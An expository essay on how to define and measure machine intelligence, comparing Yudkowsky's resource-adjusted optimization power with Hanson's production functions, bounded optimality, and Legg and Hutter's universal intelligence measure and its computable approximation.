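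Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge this kind of dependence, writing that K "is only as good as the null model", meaning the blind search. They note that for a brain circuit with 10,000 neurons and a million synapses, the blind search could be a random walk through the strengths of the connections, the firing rates or the exact sequences of spikes, and each choice gives a different K. They consider it a virtue that K forces researchers to state such choices.

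The choice of blind search does not affect comparisons on a single problem, because subtracting one amoeba's K from another's cancels the blind search and leaves the ratio of their times. When the problems differ, the blind searches no longer cancel, so a comparison between the amoeba's 2 and the flatworm's 21 depends on all the guesswork about genes. Chis-Ciure and Levin want to use K for such comparisons, placing amoebas, flatworms and the vertebrate cortex on one axis.

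### Hanson's production function

Hanson accepted, for the sake of argument, that Yudkowsky's bits might measure output, but he wanted to use a production function instead of dividing them by the resources spent. With a production function for a given task, one can ask how much output rises when one input rises and the others stay the same.

With a single input, the production function is a performance curve that shows how much optimization a system achieves with a given amount of resources. A manager deciding whether to buy more memory or let a search run for another hour needs this curve and would learn little from the ratio of optimization to resources.

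Hanson thought drawing it would be hard. It would require grouping diverse tasks and inputs into a manageable number of kinds, then deciding which inputs and features count as the system's intelligence. He considered even studying how people's output varies with their IQ, which researchers had done, pretty hard. Yudkowsky asked how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run their hedge fund, and added that data on the market value of IQ covers only the differences among humans.

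His first reply was that a partial derivative is also a quotient, since it divides a small amount of extra output by a small amount of extra resource, and he asked whether it was really much less naive. He has a point for blind search, where the thousandth draw adds 0.0014 bits, the average over the first thousand is 0.0108 bits per draw, and both figures shrink toward zero as the search goes on. But a derivative gives the slope at only one point on a curve, and Hanson wanted to keep the whole curve. A more useful measure from the curve is bits gained per doubling of resources, which is always about one for a long blind search.

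In a later discussion, a commenter sided with Hanson, arguing that giving someone more money than they can usefully spend doesn't make them stupider. Another replied that Yudkowsky's quotient counts only the resources a task needs, so a person who can solve a problem for five dollars can still do so after receiving a million. This reply answers the objection about unspent money but doesn't address blind search, which uses up all of its million draws.

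Yudkowsky's more serious objection was that dividing by resources requires them to be fungible, meaning that one unit can replace another. Computing cycles and memory are fungible, but information mostly isn't, since two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. He asked how much resource he had used, and how well he had done, if he drew on a thousand different memories to write one essay. Any definition that measures output in ideas has the same problem. For instance, *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) defines intelligence as "any measure of the efficiency" with which a system creates explanatory knowledge. A second copy of an explanation adds nothing to what the system has created, so measuring its output requires judging how much each new explanation is worth.

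Economists solve this with market prices, which put a value on every input and output. Yudkowsky answered that this only leaves the valuation to hedge funds, and that a society with stupid hedge funds will have stupid prices. Prices are even less useful for measuring how smart a whole economy is, because the economy itself produced them, and a more capable one might value the same resources quite differently or even replace money with something else. Hanson replied that a market at least helps to group and measure inputs, and that Yudkowsky would have more trouble without it.

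How useful a resource is depends on the system using it, even if resources are measured in energy, which might seem a more objective unit than money. Most systems cannot release the energy in atomic nuclei, and a diamond is no help to someone dying of thirst in a desert. A commenter who worked through these examples worried that the definition was circular, because resources seemed to be whatever an intelligent system could use.

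A single well-designed AI has a natural exchange rate between its resources. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that such a system should balance its resources so that moving a little computing power from one task to another would not raise expected utility. Expected utility then works like a currency. But an outside observer can't rely on this exchange rate. If a mind would give up two units of processing power for one unit of memory, the observer can't tell from this choice whether memory is really twice as valuable or the mind is half as good at using its processors as it should be.

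Hanson's approach works well for engineers who run a program on their own computers and can measure every input. Yudkowsky wanted to judge an economy or an unfamiliar mind from the outside, without assuming its goals, its internal tasks or the right value of its resources. He asked Hanson, or any other economist, to explain how production theory could do that.

### Ranking at equal resources

Yudkowsky's fallback, a partial ordering by performance at equal resources, lets him compare natural selection with human engineers. He wrote that if engineers had 3.85 billion years and could run 10⁴⁴ experiments, their products would be overwhelmingly superior to biology. Nobody can run that comparison, so his conclusion rests on extrapolation.

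To make the ordering exact, one can require the better system to do at least as well at every level of resources and strictly better at some level. This leaves many pairs of systems unranked. Suppose a quick route planner finds a 110-kilometer delivery route in a tenth of a second and never improves on it, while a slow planner needs an hour but finds the shortest route, 100 kilometers. The quick planner is better for a driver who is about to leave, but the slow one is better for a driver who leaves tomorrow, so neither ranks above the other.

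The same gap appears in the example of the 40-bit and 80-bit minds. A commenter observed that nobody knows what either would do with the other's resources. If the 40-bit mind is searching blindly, doubling its operations would bring it to about 41 bits, still far below 80. But the 80-bit mind might get nothing out of one trillion operations. A human brain might likewise fail with half its capacity, or gain nothing from ten times the memory. The commenter suggested treating scalability, the ability to use extra resources, as a separate dimension of intelligence.

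The ordering leaves such pairs unranked, but it needs much less information than a score. If two systems have the same goal, comparing them only requires knowing which result ranks higher, so the difficulties with the baseline measure don't arise. Nor does the comparison require an exchange rate between time and memory if both systems get the same amount of each. When the goals differ, bits are necessary again because "better" has no common meaning.

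One still has to decide which resources to equalize. IQ tests fix the time and forbid mechanical aids, but don't adjust for differences in genes or schooling. In computer Go contests, as one of Yudkowsky's readers noted, people bring their own hardware and get little extra credit for winning on a weak computer such as an Apple II. Another reader suggested matching systems by how many bits they can process per second per kilogram. If two systems have the same preferences and equal processing, the one that optimizes more must have the smarter method.

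### Putting the cost inside the goal

Several of these difficulties disappear if resources count as part of the outcome. A reader who favored this approach argued that the word "efficient" was unnecessary, since one can include any concern about efficiency in the function to be optimized. For example, a delivery firm adds its computing bill to the cost of fuel and minimizes the total, rather than dividing the quality of its routes by the computing bill.

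This rule gives sensible results for blind search. Suppose each bit adds one unit of utility and each draw subtracts 0.01. One draw nets 1.43 units and a thousand draws net 0.8. The best fixed number of draws is 144, which nets about 6.6 units, because each draw after that adds less than it subtracts. A million draws lose almost 10,000 units. A searcher can therefore use the rule to decide when to stop, which isn't possible with either the quotient or bits beyond blind search.

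Someone has to decide how much a draw counts for in resources, though, and the amount will differ between systems. The reader who defined resources as anything with competing uses concluded from that definition that dividing by resources makes sense only for intermediate goals, where whatever is left over can serve something else. On this view, it never makes sense for an agent's whole system of values, because the savings have no use outside that system. This is a good argument about how an agent should choose, but it is less persuasive about how an observer should measure, since a system that places no value on electricity could waste any amount of it and still be perfectly efficient by its own standards.

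The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian avoided having to price resources by fixing the machine. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), they took a particular computer, a class of environments and a utility function, and called a program bounded-optimal if no other program that can run on that computer achieves higher expected utility in those environments. The time a program spends thinking affects its utility because the environment changes in the meantime. If a route is needed within one second, a planner that answers in time does better than a slower one that would have found a better route. Since the machine limits both time and memory, they don't have to be combined into a single measure.

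The best program for a given machine is usually very hard to find, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard. A program meets it if, on all sufficiently hard problems, it would match the best program when run on a computer that is faster by some constant factor. A system can meet this standard even when it doesn't know its deadline. It can run its method with a limit of one second, then two, then four, then eight, and keep the last finished answer. Whenever the deadline comes, the run that produced that answer had more than a quarter of the total time, so a computer four times as fast would make up for the lost time.

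Bounded optimality compares a program with the best one its machine could run, so it doesn't show which of two machines is more intelligent. A thermostat with the best program that fits on its chip is bounded-optimal, while a far more intelligent supercomputer is not if its program is slightly wasteful.

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun did put a price on thinking, in *Thermodynamics as a Theory of Decision-Making with Information-Processing Costs* (2013). Their decision-maker starts with default probabilities p₀(x) for each option x and, by deliberating, changes them to p(x). With base-2 logarithms, the quantity to maximize is

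Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log₂[p(x) / p₀(x)].

The left-hand sum is expected utility. The right-hand sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, with its arguments in the order that gives 13.3 bits for a person who always opens the four-dial lock when random dialing is the default. Each bit subtracts 1/β from the expected utility. Yudkowsky counted those 13.3 bits as an achievement, but this formula treats them as resources spent.

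Under the formula, the best policy multiplies each option's default probability by 2 to the power βU(x) and scales the results to add up to 1. If opening the lock is worth 13.3 times the utility lost per bit, the person should deliberate just enough to open it half the time. If it is worth 20 times that loss, they should open it 99% of the time. When the loss per bit is very large, they should dial at random, and when it is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary maximization of expected utility.

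The assumption that every bit takes the same amount of resources fits some ways of thinking better than others. Someone who could ask yes-or-no questions about the code, each ruling out half the remaining possibilities, would need at most 14 questions, so the resources used would rise in proportion to the bits. In blind search, each further bit doubles the number of tries, so the assumption greatly underestimates the resources that long searches need.

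The formula is useful for predicting how a decision-maker with limited capacity will behave. It is harder to use β as a measure of intelligence, even though a higher β means easier thinking and better choices, because behavior depends only on β multiplied by utility. A person who opens the lock half the time may find thinking easy and care little about what is inside, or find it hard and care a great deal. Distinguishing these cases requires a unit of utility that means the same thing for different people, and Yudkowsky had hoped to avoid needing one by counting bits.

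## Costs paid before the performance is measured

Dividing bits by the resources a system uses while it runs leaves out the work of building it. A pocket calculator multiplies two numbers with hardly any energy, but only because engineers had already designed its circuits. Yudkowsky's suggested alternative in *Optimization* includes this work by measuring "the degree of prior cognitive optimization required" to match a result without using more resources.

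He gave no example, and the suggestion could mean two opposite things. In a wiki summary reproduced in *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, one divides by prior optimization, so a system that took a lot of building scores lower. But prior optimization could also be the score itself, measured by how much design work anyone would need to match the system without using more resources. A system that is hard to match would then score high. Yudkowsky may have meant something closer to this second reading. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, he guessed that the 80-bit mind was more "optimized" than the 40-bit one, and he counted that in its favor. He also wrote there that when a space is easy to search, he prefers to ask how easy it is to find an algorithm that searches it.

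Goetz's problem of finding the point closest to the origin shows how much it matters whether prior optimization counts as a resource or as the score. With 100 coordinates, the solution is worth 1,000 bits. Suppose a 200-bit program finds it. A random 200-bit string has a 1 in 2²⁰⁰ chance of being that program, so finding a program that does as well is worth at most 200 bits. If prior optimization counts as 200 bits of resources, the program scores 1,000/200, or 5. With 1,000 coordinates, the solution is worth 10,000 bits and the score rises to about 50, although the program has barely changed. If prior optimization is the score, the program scores 200 bits or less in both cases, which is much closer to what Legg wanted from a measure of minds.

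Scoring a system by the least work needed to design a rival also avoids setting an exchange rate between resources, because the rival only has to use no more time, memory or energy than the original. But nobody knows how little work would be enough, since there may be a simpler design that no one has thought of. What went into building an actual system is recorded, and most later discussion has counted that against the system. François Chollet, an AI researcher, based a measure on counting systems' built-in knowledge and experience against them.

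### The machine and its makers

In his reply to Legg, Yudkowsky separated object-level work, such as choosing a chess move, from meta-level work, such as making something that chooses chess moves. Kasparov had to exert himself in every game he won. Deep Blue's programmers did a fixed amount of work and could then win as many games as they liked by pressing a button, but that didn't make them better chess players than Kasparov. Yudkowsky's rule was to compare like with like, so he compared Kasparov with Deep Blue, since both choose moves, and the programmers with natural selection, which produced Kasparov's brain. He thought the economy that built the programmers' hardware should perhaps be counted alongside them.

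A programmer far better than any human might find Deep Blue as easy to write as a list of the Fibonacci numbers, but the program would play just as well. Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to a program that plays perfect checkers from the standard starting position. Its owner has nothing left to work out, but Yudkowsky still considered the program the most powerful possible optimizer for that game, "if not maximally efficient".

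People often credit a program's makers instead of the program. *Measuring Optimization Power* explains that someone who sees how a program could solve a whole series of problems will find the solutions together no more impressive than the program. Kasparov, for example, called Deep Blue's victory over him a human achievement by the IBM team and wrote that the machine was intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is. Yudkowsky once held a similar opinion. In *Re: Deep Blue - white paper* (1999), he attributed the result to brute force and called the machine "an autonomic process that happened to play chess".

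By 2008 Yudkowsky was calling Deep Blue a more powerful optimizer than Kasparov. That compares only their results. His definition of intelligence also counts the resources used, and Deep Blue examined 200 million possibilities a second, so being the more powerful optimizer doesn't make it more intelligent. Yudkowsky and Rogstad note in *Deep Blue* that modern programs play much better with much less computing power, which clearly makes them more efficient to run. Whether they are more efficient overall depends on how much work people and computers put into improving them, and on how many games that work is spread over.

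### Spreading the building costs

Suppose there are 2²⁰ possible questions, about a million, and a solver that takes 2²⁰ steps to answer any one of them. Someone runs the solver on every question in advance and stores the answers in a table. Building the table takes 2⁴⁰ steps, or about 1.1 trillion, and looking up an answer takes one. For q questions, the totals are

table: 2⁴⁰ + q steps

solver: 2²⁰ × q steps.

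Both give the same answers and so earn the same bits, which means that only the steps matter.

| Questions asked | Steps per question, table | Steps per question, solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 trillion | 1.05 million |
| 1,000 | 1.1 billion | 1.05 million |
| 1,048,577 | 1.05 million | 1.05 million |
| 1 billion | 1,100 | 1.05 million |

The table uses fewer total resources than the solver after about a million questions. If we count only the resources used to answer questions, the table is about a million times as efficient from the start. If we also count those used to build each system, the solver is about a million times as efficient for a single question.

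If the cost of building a system is included, its efficiency depends on how often it is used, which is strange for a measure of intelligence. Kasparov described Deep Blue as a $10 million alarm clock. If it cost that much to build, the building cost was about $1.7 million for each of the six games in the 1997 match. Over a million games, it would have been $10 a game, even if the machine chose its moves in exactly the same way.

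Whether a step counts as building or running can also depend on when the solver is tested. A solver could store each answer it worked out, so that a new question took 2²⁰ steps and a repeated one took one or two. However many questions it received, it would never need many more steps than either the table or the original solver. An examiner who tested it on its first day would count the long calculations as part of running it. One who tested it a few years later would find most of the answers already stored and would have to decide whether to count the steps that produced them. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) derives physical limits on computation and useful work, and concludes that a system can be efficient over long periods only if it preserves its internal informational structure.

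The example leaves out the steps needed to develop the solver. Because the solver was used to build the table, those steps belong to both totals and don't affect which is lower. They would matter if the table had been built without the solver. The break-even number of questions is the difference in steps needed to build the two, divided by the difference in steps per question, so a solver that took 2³⁹ steps to develop would lose its advantage after about half a million questions.

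A buyer who knows roughly how many questions will come up can add the resources needed to build each system to those needed to run it, and choose the system with the lower total. An observer judging the systems apart from any particular use doesn't have that number, so it may be better to report the two amounts separately and rank one system above another only if it does at least as well on both. Neither the table nor the solver would then rank above the other, as with the quick and slow route planners.

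### Tools, knowledge and other people's work

Most systems start with things they didn't build. A commenter on *Optimization* guessed that he might be able to build a motor vehicle if he had a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but on a desert island probably only a litter, or perhaps a wooden bicycle. He is equally intelligent in both places, but in the workshop he benefits from centuries of other people's work. Yudkowsky agreed, adding only that much of the extra effort comes at the end. Another commenter asked whether building a wagon in 1850 took better or more optimization than building a car in 1950, but nobody answered.

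Counting all of that history, including the evolution that made humans, would swamp everything else in the total. For a single question, the solver needed about a millionth as many steps as the table. If we add 2⁸⁰ steps of earlier work to both, their totals differ by less than one part in a trillion, and every other comparison between modern systems would come out nearly even as well.

Counting only the work that would not have happened otherwise still shows the differences. Nobody developed metalworking for one man's car, so only his hours in the workshop and the parts that someone else could have used would count. But this requires knowing what would have happened without him, which is the same difficulty as choosing a baseline. The question of credit also arises for whole species. Yudkowsky's announcement of his 2013 paper, *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, lists among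 its topics how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from smarter individuals and how much from a one-time gain in the ability to accumulate knowledge.

Other people's failed attempts are easy to overlook when counting the resources behind a performance. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems in which a slow, wasteful outer process trains a fast inner one. For example, bankruptcies gradually shape how firms plan. A firm may reject a bad strategy in an afternoon because ten competitors have already gone bankrupt trying it. The firm itself spent almost nothing on the decision, and it is not obvious how much of the competitors' losses to add.

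The commenter with the workshop also imagined two identical computers running the same software, locked underground on the moon. One has enough chemical energy and heat to work its way up to fusion power and get out, and the other does not. He asked whether the energy was part of the optimization process, and how much of the universe one has to include before the process's power has a unique value. Yudkowsky told another reader that cutting off a person's limbs makes them less powerful, but that if they can still get their way, they must be very intelligent. His answer suggests that the two computers differ in power but not in intelligence.

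Dividing achievement by energy doesn't give that result, though, because the stranded computer achieves nothing, and zero divided by any amount of energy is still zero. Comparing performance curves works better. The two machines would do equally well with equal energy, so they have the same curve and are just at different points on it.

*The ground of optimization*, a 2020 essay, defines an optimizing system as a physically closed system that contains both the optimizer and the thing being optimized, without drawing a boundary between them. Such a system tends toward a small set of target states from many starting points, even after disturbances. A team of builders and their unfinished house would be one example. This definition helps identify optimization but not measure its efficiency, because a closed system takes in no outside resources to count, and the builders have no score separate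 from the house.

Inherited information can be even more misleading than inherited tools. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot can then achieve far more than Einstein by thinking of actions that would never occur to Einstein. Counting the money as a resource accounts for whatever the idiot buys, but not for the login, which takes a few seconds of typing and has a very improbable result.

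If the password is ten random letters and digits, counting capitals separately, a random guess has a 1 in 62¹⁰ chance of being right, so logging in scores 59.5 bits. Somebody supplied those bits, and subtracting them leaves zero, which seems fair. The result is much worse when prior optimization is the score instead of a cost. Anyone trying to match the idiot would have to find the password too, so knowing it raises the idiot's score by up to 59.5 bits. Under this measure, which handled Goetz's problem well, a system scores higher for having been told a secret.

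Subtraction is harder to justify for an engineering handbook. It contains far more information than a password, but an engineer uses only a little of it on any one bridge, and the rest may be useful for hundreds of others. The resources spent on it therefore have to be divided among all of them, as with the table of answers. The handbook also doesn't help a reader who cannot follow it. One can test for this dependence on the reader by giving Einstein and the idiot the same aids. Einstein would do at least as well with the password as the idiot does, but the idiot would get little from Einstein's library.

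### The circularity objection

Counting the resources a system uses, whether before or during the performance, requires a definition of a resource. The commenter who suspected that the definition of intelligence was circular noted that energy alone is not enough, since not every system can exploit it, and tried defining a resource as anything that can help steer the future in many situations. But that means anything *some system* can use for steering, and the obvious way to describe such a system is to call it intelligent.

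The commenter considered two solutions. The first was to keep plain energy as the unit, on the grounds that a sufficiently capable system might be able to build whatever machinery it needed to release energy from any source. This fails for any system with limited abilities and supplies, because there will always be some source it can't use. The second was to count a system's physical size as a resource, but the commenter feared that black holes would then rank as the most intelligent systems.

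A better reply is to define a resource as anything with competing uses or, in economists' terms, an opportunity cost. This definition mentions goals and available actions but not intelligence, so it avoids the circularity. It also fits how economists talk. DBx (2024), in *Quotation of the Day*, quotes the economist Wilfred Beckerman's point that whether a material is a resource depends on current techniques, costs and demand, and adds that human creativity turned a black mixture of molecules into a resource.

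However, the reply has the awkward consequence that learning something can make a system less efficient. Suppose a town that knows nothing of nuclear power builds a wall out of uranium ore. Stone would have worked just as well, but the town has no other use for the ore, so using it costs nothing. Once the townspeople learn to make reactor fuel, building the same wall in the same way becomes expensive, so they are now less efficient at building walls with ore. A system's costs therefore still depend on what it knows how to do, even though the definition isn't circular.

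One could instead assess every system's resource use as if it had the abilities of some standard user. *Measuring intelligence and reverse-engineering goals* takes a related approach, defining intelligence roughly as the tendency to achieve things that are useful for almost any goal. For example, harnessing the energy of stars would help a machine whether its only goal was to make paperclips or staples. This gives a list of resources that doesn't depend on one system's goals, but acquiring energy raises a system's score under this definition, whereas using energy counts against it under Yudkowsky's. A measure that did both would be closer to net gain than to efficiency.

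Opportunity cost is also hard to observe. Thirlby argued in *Subjective theory of value and accounting cost* that the cost of a decision is the alternative the decision-maker gives up, and that nobody can discover it by recording where the money or materials went. If Thirlby is right, an observer can count a machine's steps and joules without learning what the machine gave up by using them. That conflicts with Yudkowsky's wish to recognize intelligence by watching a system, without assuming what it wants.

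Measuring resources by opportunity cost makes it hard to count the computation used to build a system. Once a computer has used 2⁴⁰ steps to fill a table, those steps can't go to anything else. Economists call this a sunk cost and advise ignoring it, which would leave only the single step of looking up an answer and whatever else the memory could have held. To count the table's construction, an observer has to value the steps as of the day someone decided to build it, when the computer could still have been doing something else.

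## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which charges nothing for resources

Legg and Hutter's measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) ignores resources, so there is no need to decide how much memories, inherited tools or past computation should count. They informally defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then expressed each part of that definition mathematically.

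### Building the measure

An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. Legg and Hutter used rewards because nobody can explain a goal to a dog or an arbitrary machine, but a trainer can reward a dog for doing the right thing. In their example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins strongly favor heads, a good player will eventually notice and switch to guessing two.

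Formally, the agent π is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. The environment μ is a similar rule for observations and rewards. The definition does not depend on how the agent arrives at its probabilities, so π can describe a program or a person pressing buttons.

Which agent earns more total reward can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 it trails by about 900 to 936. The usual solution is to shrink rewards by a constant factor for each round of delay, but whoever picks the factor decides how far ahead the agent should look. With a factor of 0.95, it looks about 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter wanted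 a single definition without such a setting, so they admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The balance between early and late rewards is then part of each environment. The value of agent π in environment μ, written V(π, μ), is the total reward the agent can expect there.

The "wide range" consists of every such environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Coin tossing qualifies because its probabilities are computable, even though its results are not. There are infinitely many of these environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. IQ tests also use this principle. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers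 and continues with 58.

Legg and Hutter measured simplicity using Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on a chosen reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it, while a record of a trillion coin flips almost certainly has a very high K because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it. Changing the reference machine changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that makes one machine simulate the other.

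Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The universal intelligence of an agent, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is therefore

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all the environments. One with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Earning an extra 0.01 in the 10-bit environment raises Υ about ten times as much as going from nothing to a perfect score in the 20-bit one. Simplicity weights are open to objections of their own, but because they are unequal, the no-free-lunch theorems don't apply.

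Each environment's weight depends on its complexity, not its difficulty. A very complex environment can still give the full reward whatever the agent does.

### From random moves to AIXI

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, but Legg and Hutter could rank some agents by reasoning about them. An agent that acts at random ranks last, except for agents that try to fail. Its score is low but not zero, because some environments reward any action.

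Deep Blue plays chess better than almost anyone, but chess has little weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe. Deep Blue also gets little reward in other environments. Legg and Hutter placed it below a very simple learner that keeps a table of the average reward that has followed each action after each observation. The learner takes the action that looks best 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. It would play chess badly, but it can exploit simple patterns in a great many environments.

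The simple learner can't remember what it just did. One of Legg and Hutter's environments shows the agent nothing and rewards it only for doing something different from last time, so the agent has to alternate. A learner whose table covers the last two rounds can discover this, but it still fails on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward every round. Climbing earns nothing at first, but sliding back down then earns more than five times as much as two rounds of rest. An agent that adds up its estimates of the next two rewards will climb.

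Legg and Hutter argued that each of these learners is more intelligent than the one before, because it can adapt to every pattern the earlier one could. This may not hold, since a bigger table takes longer to fill. If only the current action matters, the learner with the longer memory has to learn the same fact separately for each recent history, and may miss rewards that the simpler learner collects.

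AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had already described, scores highest because Υ comes from an ordering of agents that he had designed around it. Before each action, AIXI considers every computable environment, weights it by its simplicity and by how well it fits the history so far, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI, since K is not computable. Even if it were, calculating the expected rewards would take far too long.

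Legg and Hutter didn't know where humans would rank. Much of the human brain is specialized for human senses, so they thought people might not score much higher than some learning programs.

### A computable approximation

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the definition into a practical test. They generated programs at random and used each one as an environment. Each extra bit halves a program's chance of being drawn, so the sampling applies the weights without the need to calculate K. An agent's score is its average reward over the sample. An earlier test of sequence prediction, the C-test, did calculate complexities, which meant running more than 2 trillion programs to find the complexity of a single 15-symbol one.

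The programs were in BF, a language with eight symbols. Legg and Veness added an instruction for producing random symbols. They discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 steps to respond in any round, which left about 90%. They ran each remaining program twice, with its rewards reversed the second time, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

In trials of 100,000 rounds, the agents finished in the expected order. The random agent scored zero, and an agent that tracked only the average reward for each action did better. Three versions of Q-learning, a standard method for learning the long-run value of actions, scored higher still, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI, scored highest. In shorter trials every learner scored lower, and MC-AIXI did worse relative to the others because its more complex model of the world took longer to learn. Legg and Veness tried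 and failed to modify it to do as well in short trials. This supports the doubt about bigger tables, since the ranking of a quick simple learner and a slow powerful one depended on how long they had to learn.

MC-AIXI plans by simulating possible futures before each move. Increasing the number of simulations consistently raised its score, while lengthening its memory seemed to stop helping beyond a certain point. More computing power could therefore raise its score, but the score would not reflect the extra computation. The limit of 1,000 steps applied only to the environments.

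The results hardly changed when Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols on the program's tape or gave the programs more time. But they tried only one language, BF, so the test is weak evidence about other reference machines. They also mention another group's experiment, in which people did no better than simple Q-learning. That fits the earlier guess about humans, but the experiment's environments had a random structure, which Legg and Veness suspected suits algorithms better than people.

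### Should intelligence include efficiency?

Several of the definitions that Legg and Hutter collected, including Kurzweil's, mention limited resources. Legg and Hutter considered this addition "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits on computation are unavoidable, every agent faces them and the definition needn't mention them. If the limits are avoidable, someone might discover a vastly more powerful kind of computer, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They added that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

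Legg and Hutter made a similar reply to W. D. Smith, who had proposed a test that scores agents over time on problems in the class P. A computer can solve these problems in a time that grows no faster than some power of their size. Suppose a breakthrough allowed agents to solve some harder problems from the class NP, where solutions are quick to check but may be very slow to find. Legg and Hutter argued that these agents would surely be more intelligent, and they saw no reason to build a practical restriction into the definition of intelligence.

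Legg and Hutter still wrote that a key goal of AI was to find the algorithms that achieve the most intelligence per unit of computation. They called this ratio the efficiency of intelligence. Yudkowsky calls roughly the same thing intelligence, so the disagreement is partly about which quantity should have that name.

The argument that resource limits are superfluous doesn't work for Υ, because the formula doesn't account for those limits. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, note that in this framework the agent computes outside the environment. The environment doesn't advance until the agent acts, so an agent that thinks for a million years before each move scores as high as one that makes the same moves in a second. If Υ already reflected real-world limits, AIXI couldn't have the highest score.

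More powerful computers don't refute Yudkowsky either. A machine that does in one step what used to take a trillion is very efficient, so it would rate highly under his definition too. The reply to Smith is a good objection to leaving out hard problems, but a test can include the hardest problems and still count the resources an agent uses on them.

The rat is a better objection. Dividing performance by brain size would make it hundreds of times as intelligent as a human, which is hard to accept. But Yudkowsky's fallback was to compare systems at equal resources, which doesn't give this result. Under that comparison, we would consider what the rat's kind of brain could do if it were as large as ours. If it could do much more than a human can, it seems reasonable to call it the better mind at that size. So the example is an objection to dividing performance by resources, but not to every way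 of considering resources.

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, the computer scientists Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) gave probably the best reason for including time in a measure of intelligence. If computation doesn't matter, an exhaustive search may be good enough, and building an intelligent system looks much easier than it is. They also thought that a system that quickly finds a reasonable action, and improves it given more time, seems more adaptable than one that takes a long time to produce anything good. They acknowledged the counterargument that dull solvers seem unable to solve many difficult problems even with unlimited time. Psychologists accordingly distinguish tests of speed from tests of potential and put intelligence tests in the second group. But Hernández-Orallo and Dowe thought that treating speed and intelligence as independent went too far.

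Legg and Hutter came close to making the same case. When discussing whether a child is as intelligent as an adult, they observed that trying a vast number of solutions might eventually work without much intelligence, and concluded that intelligence seems to be the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as possible. Υ reflects this, because an agent that needs thousands of rounds to learn will often miss most of the reward. They described a fast learner as "data efficient".

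So Υ does penalize the use of one resource, trials in the environment. An agent loses reward if it blindly tries a million actions there, but not if it blindly tries them in its own simulation between two moves. This is consistent with judging agents only by their outward behavior, and Legg and Hutter were willing to accept even a gigantic lookup table as intelligent if it performed well. It is less consistent with their reason for valuing quick learning, since the agent that searches in simulation is also just trying a vast number of solutions.

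### Comparing the two definitions

The wiki of the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, compares the two definitions and notes that Yudkowsky's also accounts for resources. They differ in other ways too.

| | Yudkowsky | Legg and Hutter |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The system's own preferences | Rewards from the environment |
| Unit | Bits, based on how rare the result is | Expected reward, from 0 to 1 |
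| Weights | No rule for combining domains | 2^(−K) for each environment |
| Resources | All of them, with no settled method | Only trials, through lost reward |
| Calculation | Bits where the baseline is known, but no overall formula | An exact formula that nobody can compute, only approximate |

A capable machine that cares only about counting grains of sand would ignore the rewards and get a low Υ, but it could still score highly by Yudkowsky's definition. But an examiner using Υ never has to work out what a system wants. Legg and Hutter admitted that it is slightly artificial for rewards to come from the environment, since the pain of touching something hot arises inside a person. However, if the agent controlled its own rewards, it could give itself the maximum. They thought a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the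 agent.

In Υ, the environment sets the zero and unit that utilities otherwise lack, so no baseline measure is necessary. The scale is still somewhat arbitrary, because the total reward can't exceed 1 but can be much smaller. An environment whose total reward never exceeds 0.001 can add at most a thousandth of its weight to any agent's score.

The definitions also treat luck differently. Legg and Hutter imagined a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each. A player who answers yes gets the note. By the 13th note any sensible player has noticed this and says yes, but this time the questioner pulls out a gun and shoots. A player who missed the pattern might say no and survive. The survivor scores higher in bits of optimization, which depend on the actual outcome. Υ averages over environments and gives more weight to those where the pattern continues, because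 they are simpler, so the player who noticed the pattern scores higher overall.

### Charging for the environment's time

To make their measure computable, Legg and Hutter suggested replacing K with something that also counts running time. One candidate was the speed prior, a way of weighting programs devised by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. The other was a measure by the computer scientist Leonid Levin,

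Kt(x) = the smallest value of (length of p in bits + log₂ of its running time),

where p can be any program that produces x. Suppose a 100-bit program takes 2²⁰ steps, or about a million, to produce x. Its total is 120. A 110-bit program that takes 32 steps has a total of 115, so Kt prefers it even though it is longer. This fits the intuition that a very short program isn't really simple if it takes an enormous time to run.

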